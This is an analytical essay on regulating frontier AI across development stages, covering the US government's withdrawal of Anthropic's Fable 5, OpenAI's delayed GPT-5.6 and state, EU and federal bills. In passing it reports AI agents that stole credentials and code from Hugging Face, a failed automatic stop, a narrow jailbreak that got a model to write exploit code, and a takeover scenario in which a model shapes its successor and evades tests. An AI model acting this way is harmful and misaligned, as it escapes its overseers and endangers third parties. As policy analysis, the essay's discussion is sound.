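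Whether faster research makes AI safer also depends on how much of it goes into safety. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic ended the check before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic publishes its own measurements of its computing use, but a company that wants an exemption for the sake of safety work should let someone else verify such measurements.

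A rule can avoid much of the conflict by limiting what a model may do rather than who may study it. A safety researcher can question a model in a sandbox without giving it access to the internet or the code that trains its successor. OpenAI took a similar approach when it restored limited access under closer monitoring. The first version of its safeguards was deliberately cautious and still caused unnecessary interruptions, which the company has been making adjustments to reduce.

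Some safety work, however, requires giving a model broad permissions. Researchers can only test whether a monitor catches a model misbehaving during real engineering work by letting the model do that work. Delaying the experiment would slow safety research, and a reviewer would have to weigh that delay against the damage the model could do during the experiment.

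## What does a review at public release catch, and what does it miss?

Reviewing a model only when a company offers it to outsiders avoids delaying safety research or having to decide exactly when staff use began. Release is also when strangers, possibly a great many of them, can start to misuse the model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company had deployed Claude Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people when the US government restricted it, three days after launch.

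By public release, the developer has finished the model, so reviewers can test what people will use. They can also test the safeguards around it, which may not exist earlier. Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. A reviewer who tested only the model without its classifiers would learn how well it can hack, but not how hard it is for a customer to get its help with hacking.

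A public release is also hard to hide, so a regulator would soon know if a company had skipped the review. By contrast, a company can widen staff use week by week without anyone outside noticing.

The review matters most when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because the developer can't recall them afterwards. By contrast, Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off on the day the government's order arrived.

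Reviewers at public release can influence only how far a danger spreads, as was the case for the board that read the H5N1 papers in 2011. In 2026 the United States tried this kind of review on two of its leading AI companies.

### The order of 2 June

The government had been testing some models before release since 2024, under voluntary agreements with developers. In *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which later renegotiated those agreements and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

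In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking skills worried officials. According to Tech Policy Press, some of them publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new drugs. President Trump chose something much weaker. His executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

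The order gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model still under development was covered and, if it was, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government would help choose these partners, organisations that get a model early so that they can, for example, strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14.

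The 30 days come before the first release to partners, which may be well before the public gets the model. This timing is sensible because partners may receive a version with fewer safeguards. But the trigger measures only hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would not trigger a review. The order also gives the reviewer no power, so a developer can decline to take part, or take part and release the model even if the review finds problems.

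### Fable 5 is withdrawn after three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. In the weeks before, the US government, Britain's AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says none of them found a "universal jailbreak", meaning a trick that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of hacking tasks.

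Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower trick. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts made the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model, wherever they were. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

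The government and Anthropic disagree about almost everything that led to the letter. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blames the company for not taking the government's request for fixes seriously. Officials had reportedly told Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the new order. They also said that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials gave no details on the first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

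Anthropic afterwards ran the tasks in Amazon's report on other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, attackers could get elsewhere whatever they lost when Fable 5 was withdrawn. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, and its claim is specific enough for others to check.

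The government's evidence is harder to examine. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). He named CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. But in June officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. Outsiders therefore had only the company's tests and the officials' statements to rely on.

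Anthropic took about two weeks to make the fix. It trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why every customer had to lose the model while Anthropic improved them.

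### What testing before launch could not settle

Within three days of launch, Amazon found a trick that thousands of hours of pre-launch testing had missed. More testers with more varied ideas will usually find something new, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. A review at release can show how hard the safeguards are to beat, but it can't guarantee that nobody will beat them. A government that expects such a guarantee will end up recalling one model after another.

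Somebody therefore has to decide, after release, which flaws justify a recall. No agreed scale for this existed on 12 June. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak by how much it adds to what a user can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it can be turned into a real attack, and how easily other people could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is correct.

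The legal basis was also shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the letter treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, which the department had never done before. The letter also treated using the model over the internet as an export. The department had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, and Congress was still considering a bill to give it power over such access. One of the two legal grounds concerns military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet the letter covered every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

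Export law was also a poor fit because it sorts users by nationality, whereas the danger comes from what a person does with the model. As written, the letter would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 but stopped a Canadian security engineer trying to fix a hospital's software.

### GPT-5.6 waits twelve days

In the first week of June, OpenAI said it would comply with the order (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, it launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI said the government had asked for this limit after a preview of the model's abilities. Sam Altman called the limit "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch. The company described it as a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration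 on a repeatable process. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

This intervention was much less disruptive than the one against Anthropic. It came before the public had the model, so no customer lost a product, and twelve days is a short wait. But it was based on a request, with no published standard for OpenAI to meet and no formal decision to appeal. CAISI's public reports were also on hold, so people outside the process couldn't tell whether the extra days had uncovered a problem.

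The day before news broke that GPT-5.6 had been cleared for public release, OpenAI resumed the hacking evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face. While officials were deciding whether to allow the release, the greater danger came from an internal test.

### Is this a licence?

The 60 days ended at the start of August. A White House official said the framework was finished on time (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026), but the White House did not publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies that attended a meeting about it agreed to the arrangement, while those that weren't invited had to guess at the contents. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and a month later, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

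Part of the framework leaked, and Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. Officials encouraged companies to hand over models as close to public release as possible. That lets reviewers test nearly finished safeguards, but it also means they find problems late. During the 30-day review, the company would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log who used it. These are good precautions for a dangerous model, but staff might already have been using it for months before they start.

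The framework exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download, even though nobody can undo their release. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and their developers have little reason to ask Washington for permission. NIST lists work by its testing centre on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, but Z.ai had already released it. At that point, testers can only warn people about the model.

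*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the arrangement is voluntary "in name only". It accepts that no single step amounts to a licence, but argues that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, without an act of Congress. On this view, the controls on Fable 5 were a warning to every other developer, and OpenAI's cooperation two weeks later showed that the warning had worked.

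Two cases are limited evidence, and OpenAI had promised to cooperate before Anthropic got its letter. But Kessler's testimony makes the argument difficult to dismiss. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward, he answered that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer may legally release a covered model without asking anyone, but it then risks losing the product a few days later through a private letter based on evidence it may not see. This gives the government nearly the same power as requiring approval before release, without the deadlines or published standards that a licensing law would normally contain.

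The secrecy also makes favouritism possible. The Center for American Progress imagines the Republican Party's national committee getting a new model before an election while the Democrats' committee has to wait. It gives no evidence that anything like this has happened, but outsiders couldn't easily find out if it did. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) also objects to an evaluation whose criteria and reasoning the public can't see. In November the Associated Press reported that staff at CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, carried by PBS News as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), raised concerns about the testers' independence.

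The Center for American Progress, a think tank, accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. It asks Congress to give the government a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure and review by the courts. Anthropic said on the day it lost Fable 5 that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set in law. Some bills in Congress would make review before release compulsory.

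### The gap between staff and everyone else

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 essay, argues that even a well-written law of this kind could do harm if it applied only to release. It appeared on a blog of AI Futures, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario of how AI might escape human control. Its main concern is an AI taking power for itself or for a small group of people. In a simplified version of the argument, a company uses a model internally to do AI research, and the model helps to build a more capable one. The company releases the successor, which takes over if it has that aim and is able to. If it isn't able to, the company uses it to build the next model, and the cycle repeats.

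A review at public release may come too late to prevent the disaster in this story, even though the disaster happens after a release. By then, the earlier model, working inside the company, has already shaped its successor's goals. The dangerous successor may be clever enough to pass the reviewer's tests or to win the political argument about its own release. It might also escape, or somebody might steal its weights, and then no release decision would matter.

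Delaying public release leaves the public with older models, so society has less chance to understand and react to the newest ones, which only a few people can use. The essay tentatively concludes that governments and companies shouldn't delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. For models that can nearly automate AI research, it recommends releasing them to the public before using them for that research.

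The essay concedes that holding back the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse probably makes people safer in the short term. It describes the effect of delay as unclear over one to five years and likely harmful over longer periods, because society would have had less practice dealing with such models. It also concedes that a public model helps competitors speed up their AI research, which it calls plausibly the biggest drawback of early release.

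These concessions matter more for some dangers than for others. In cybersecurity, a short delay can do lasting good, because if trusted partners get a month to find and repair flaws in widely used software, those flaws are gone when attackers get the model. The essay says that a limited release misses most of the benefits of a public one, but it captures much of this one. In biology, a month's delay only postpones the risk unless reviewers use it to test whether the model's safeguards stop people from getting dangerous help, because nobody can patch the human immune system in that time.

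The length of the gap matters too. The government kept Fable 5 from the public for 19 days and GPT-5.6 for 12. By the time the essay appeared, Anthropic had voluntarily kept the first version of Mythos from the public for four months. A review with a firm 30-day limit would add modestly to a gap that companies already create themselves. Without a limit, the essay's warning becomes much more serious, because staff could keep using a blocked model indefinitely to build better ones.

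So the argument is stronger against relying on release review alone than against having it at all. A short, fixed delay can protect people from misuse while defenders prepare, but it does nothing about a model that is already helping to design its successor. It also gives the public a reason to think somebody has dealt with the danger.

### Models that never come out

A company can avoid a release review by never releasing the model. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios in November, Mills (2026) reported that people at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them. Some thought the companies should stop training new ones. More than two dozen sources described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and hard to contain or control in internal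 tests.

The sources are anonymous and describe a debate among staff, not a company decision. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility began in training, and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow more security work.

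If companies kept their best models to themselves, customers could not misuse them against one another, but the dangers of theft, escape and unseen AI research would remain. A law that required review only at release would then cover the weaker models that companies sell and exempt the strongest ones.

Mills also describes a middle course, in which the companies keep their most powerful models but offer outsiders products for business, science or mathematics. A customer might receive a drug design or software from a model that no outsider can query directly. Lawmakers would have to decide whether selling a model's output counts as releasing the model.

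## Which stages do existing laws and proposed bills cover?

Laws in California and New York, and probably in the European Union, require a company to assess the dangers of using its strongest model in-house and give officials some information about them, even if it never releases the model. None of these laws requires permission to train a model, give it to staff or release it. Several bills in Congress would require permission, at different stages.

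### California and New York

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both apply to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and both put most of their duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois has since passed a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Only Illinois requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

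California's SB 53 deliberately does not require a model to pass a review before its developer can proceed. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later laws. In this account, companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and government bodies check their claims. Kwon and Casper are sceptical of these checks, because they found no independent way for officials in either California or New York to verify what a company tells them.

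Neither law requires much during training. New York makes large developers file a statement with its Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years. The statement identifies the developer but not its internal models. California has no such requirement. Both states require a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model to the public.

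The rules on internal use are more detailed. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. It must review its assessments when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". If it reports a serious incident, it must state whether the incident involved internal use. It must send officials a confidential summary of its assessments of the risk from internal use every three months. However, California lets a developer choose another "reasonable" schedule if it tells the state in writing.

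Neither law defines "extensively". Suppose one company lets 2,000 employees ask a new model questions, while another lets four researchers run one over a weekend as several hundred agents that can edit training code. The second company is taking more risk, despite having far fewer users. Kwon and Casper point out that the laws don't specify whether to count the time staff spend with a model, the systems the model connects to or how much the company relies on its work.

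The quarterly summaries cover internal use of any extent, so the vague word doesn't affect them. But it does affect the rule that comes closest, in either law, to a checkpoint before staff use the model. The developer decides when that rule applies, reviews its own model, and can go ahead without anyone's approval.

The duty to report incidents also has limits. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of state laws with a federal draft, notes that the states' definitions of a critical safety incident require actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss. They also cover some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face stole credentials and code but injured nobody, so a developer could argue that it didn't have to report a similar attack.

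### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act also relies heavily on safety frameworks that developers write themselves, an approach that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* calls an emerging consensus. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply, and the Code details the rules for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American figure, poses this risk.

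A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross that threshold, so the notice can arrive before training ends. Companies that sign the Code also agree to assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development. When they put a model on the market, they must give regulators a detailed report on its abilities and test results.

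Whether the Act covers internal use is less clear, because it has different rules for a model and for an AI system, which is a model combined with tools and other software. A developer's duties for a model begin when it places the model on the market. For a system, they can also begin when the developer "puts it into service", which includes supplying it "for own use". Kwon and Casper explain how these rules could together reach a model that only staff use:

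1. The developer connects its unreleased model to tools and company infrastructure, which makes the model part of a system.
2. Staff in the EU start working with the system, so the developer has put it into service for its own use.
3. Recital 97, a passage in the Act's preamble, states that the developer should then count as having placed the model on the market.

The argument is plausible but untested, and a recital only guides the interpretation of a law. A developer could also try to avoid the Act by keeping its internal users outside the EU, or by claiming the exemption for systems whose sole purpose is scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think this exemption should not cover a model that speeds up work on commercial products, but a company whose model does AI research has reason to disagree.

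Even if the Act applies, they expect regulators to receive mainly a high-level description of the company's safety procedures for internal systems, because the Code ties the detailed report to placing a model on the market. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. But taking a model off the market would not necessarily stop the developer's staff from using it.

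Article 2 of China's main rules on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering a service to the public in mainland China. The rules therefore don't cover a model used only by its developer's staff, however capable it is.

### What regulators cannot see or keep up with

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in how American and European rules treat internal use: the scope is unclear, assessments are fixed while systems keep changing, and regulators don't know which systems exist.

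Kwon and Casper also find the scope unclear in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Developers would have to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and weights on request, and could not deploy a model unless they complied. Because the bill defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody, Kwon and Casper conclude that it has no means of enforcement against a developer that refuses to cooperate and never releases its model. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, by the research institute MIRI, calls the bill a great first step but criticises it for requiring no disclosure before training or internal use. MIRI regards superintelligence as a threat to everyone even before a company starts using it.

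Fixed assessments suit products that stay the same between versions, but internal models often change between versions. A developer might assess a coding model in January, when it can only read the company's code. In February, staff might let it edit test programs, then connect it to another model that schedules experiments, then allow it to start small training runs, with the company considering each change minor. By March, the model could influence how the company trains its successor, and nobody would have assessed that combination of permissions.

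The EU Code handles changes to a model better than the state laws do, because it requires an update when a model's abilities change materially, citing access to additional tools as an example. But the developer judges what is material. In California and New York, developers write their own criteria for when a changed model needs a new disclosure. The quarterly summary would eventually follow, but without the underlying test results.

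The last gap is that, to establish that a law applies, a regulator needs to know how much computing power a company used or what its model can do. It often can't demand that information until it has established that the law applies. New York's register helps the state find developers. California instead requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous way to report concerns, and protects those who speak up. New York's law has no equivalent protection.

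Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so officials can probably identify those companies more easily than they can learn which models each one has and what those models are doing. A clearer definition of "extensively" or a monthly report would help little if officials still had to accept the company's description of its own models.

### From SB 1047 to the FRONTIER Act

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have regulated training itself. Before training began, developers of the largest models would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and build the ability to shut it down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy. The shutdown requirement looks more reasonable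 now that OpenAI's automatic stop has failed during a real incident.

In Congress, an early draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026 followed the states' approach, but DLA Piper warned that it could override the three state laws. The FRONTIER Act, whose sponsors included Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, went further. It went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), two days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack.

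The July version has three tiers of duties, which the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out:

- A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. It must publish a transparency report at release and report critical safety incidents.
- A "large" developer also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. It must register, publish a safety framework, pay for an annual outside audit and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use.
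- A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses, to assess its safety measures continuously.

The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), avoids two weaknesses of the state laws. A large developer's framework must cover how it decides whether to use a model internally, not only whether to use it "extensively". The bill also counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, so the developer would have had to report an incident like the July attack.

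The bill would not require routine approval, but it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or deployment if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and then appeal to the courts. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

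This process is much fairer than the private letter that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June. Under the bill, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through such an order, though they could still try to act on other grounds, such as export control.

The verification organisation would partly make up for regulators' limited view of the largest companies. It could examine unredacted records at any time, and would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary. A smaller developer with a dangerous internal model would have only an annual audit.

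Officials could disagree about what counts as "imminent", much as reviewers of pathogen research disagreed about "reasonably anticipated". The word means "present or impending", and a model with strong hacking skills arguably poses a present risk every day. The power over development may also be narrower than it looks. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than $10^{26}$ operations, so a developer could argue that an order can't stop a run that hasn't reached that number.

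Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with two other proposals and finds it the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. The revised bill still lets the government block dangerous models. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, but the revision leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

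### Who would need permission, and when

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require review before public release. Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. They say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Putting that approach into law would improve on private requests and an unpublished framework, but review at release would not cover use by the developer's own staff.

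Schiff seems aware of this problem. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. MONITOR and FRONTIER both rely on independent verification organisations.

A separate group of senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, has been discussing a federal power to block releases. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on their talks. Developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and could challenge a blocked release in federal court. The proposal would override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text at that point.

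In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". They also wanted independent audits to be compulsory, because companies decide how much to disclose when transparency is voluntary.

The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to that request. Sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, it is the only one of the three leading bills with formal support from both parties. The sponsors published an outline on 19 November, and *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents it as a minimum that states could exceed. A fuller draft followed in early December.

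According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable if unintended actions by their models harmed outsiders. How well the test before internal deployment works will depend on how the final text defines the start of that deployment, which California's law leaves vague. But evaluators working inside the company would at least see a trial with four researchers turn into everyday use.

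The draft could also affect training, because it would let CAISI, the federal testing centre, require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' abilities grow or on what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that this power would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research, and they call SAFE the first bill to address the pace of development directly.

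Limits on abilities would be hard to enforce. METR spent weeks inside Anthropic and could still give only a wide range for how fast the company was improving its models, so a company near its limit could dispute almost any measurement. Limits on inputs such as computing power would be easier to check, but better methods can make a model more capable without more computing power.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September, would require permission at the earliest stage. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that it would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would need a permit to work on "advanced" AI that falls short of superintelligence, and would have to give the department complete access to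 their data centres and computer systems. The department would define "advanced" and could change the threshold as the technology improved. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports prison sentences of up to 20 years and 10-year bans on individuals working in the industry.

A permit before training would address theft and escape better than any later review. But like the July 2026 policy on pathogen research, the bill combines a ban, a vague boundary and severe penalties, so it too could delay harmless projects and discourage researchers from work near that boundary.

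Senator Mark Warner's proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board uses a different trigger. A July text defines a frontier model by its performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). The definition includes a model that "could be modified to exhibit" such performance, so an unfinished or unreleased model could qualify if someone had tested it or could predict what more training would do.

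| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Stages and main duties | Trigger | Reviewer | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Internal use: risk review and quarterly summaries; release: transparency report | $10^{26}$ operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Developer | No approval needed at any stage |
| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect January 2027 | As in California, plus registration before development | As in California | Developer | No approval needed at any stage |
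| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Model rules apply since August 2025 | Training: notice and risk assessment; internal use: probably covered; release: detailed report | Presumed at $10^{25}$ operations | Developer, under the European Commission | Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the market |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Introduced September 2025 | Any stage: materials on request; release: no deployment without compliance | $10^{26}$ operations | Department of Energy | Release only |
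| FRONTIER Act, July version | In committee; Trahan has since issued a revision | Internal use: framework, audits and risk reports; release: transparency report; emergency orders at all stages | $10^{26}$ operations, with higher tiers by revenue and spending | Auditors and licensed private verifiers | Commerce secretary can suspend development, internal use or deployment in an emergency |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced 3 December 2026 | Release: approval | Advanced models | Independent verifiers and a Commerce Department regulator | Release needs approval |
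| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Development: possible limits on pace; internal use and release: government testing | Frontier models | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary can block release and issue emergency orders |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced September 2026 | Development: permit for advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | "Advanced" AI, as the department defines it | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Development needs a permit |

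Congress has passed none of these bills. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats will then be in the majority, which may help the stricter proposals, but Wilkins doubts whether the party's moderates will support the superintelligence ban.

Most of the SAFE draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law, a timetable that Hashim and colleagues call the draft's biggest problem. Even if Congress moved quickly and passed it in March 2027, routine testing before internal use would begin only around September 2028. Until then the government would depend mainly on the emergency orders, which the commerce secretary could issue almost immediately. The government would have to learn of a dangerous internal model in time to use them.

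## What should set off a review?

Emergency orders and routine tests both need a trigger, a rule that decides which models officials must review. Most laws and bills so far use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it took to train a model. A trigger could instead depend on what a model can do, what it is forecast to be able to do, or how the developer's staff use it. Any of these triggers can miss a dangerous model or send a harmless one to reviewers who are short of time.

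| Trigger | Earliest useful reading | Who can take the reading | Closest match in pathogen policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, from the plan | Developer; outsiders can only estimate | The list of agents |
| Measured ability | Once there is a model to test | Anyone with full access to the model | The 2026 test of societal consequences |
| Forecast ability | Before training | Mainly the developer | "Reasonably anticipated" results |
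| Use | The first day staff work with the model | Developer, from its own records | Yearly re-examination of approved projects |

### Counting operations

A short formula gives a good estimate of the compute that pretraining a language model takes:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

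A model with 400 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about

$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (2 \times 10^{13}) = 4.8 \times 10^{25}$$

operations. That is nearly five times the EU's line of $10^{25}$, but less than half of California's $10^{26}$. The developer would need about 42 trillion tokens to take the same model over the California line. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. $N$ then counts only those, so a model's advertised size can be misleading.

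The developer chooses both numbers, so it knows before the model exists roughly how much compute pretraining will take. Outsiders have to guess, and Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, says people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so the formula leaves it out. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California's total includes it, along with fine-tuning and other material modifications. If the developer in the example used as much compute again for reinforcement learning, the total would be $9.6 \times 10^{25}$, still just under the threshold, though the model could be far more capable than it was after pretraining. With slightly more compute, the model would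 cross the threshold late in training, after an early review had treated it as exempt.

Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, causes a bigger gap. Training a "student" with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes only about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, less than a third of the EU's threshold, even if training its "teacher" took a hundred times as many. Orrick's summary of the computing California counts doesn't mention the teacher's training.

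Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. In a reply on the online forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that new methods in 2026 made each operation go about three times as far. If so, a model that used to take $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations would now take $10^{26}$, and one more small improvement would put an equally dangerous model below California's threshold.

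### Anthropic's disclosure

This had already happened to many of Anthropic's models. On 4 December 2026 Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. McCandlish added that many had used far fewer and, according to backslashN, clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. According to a note on Willison's blog (2025), Anthropic had said in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a $10^{26}$ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

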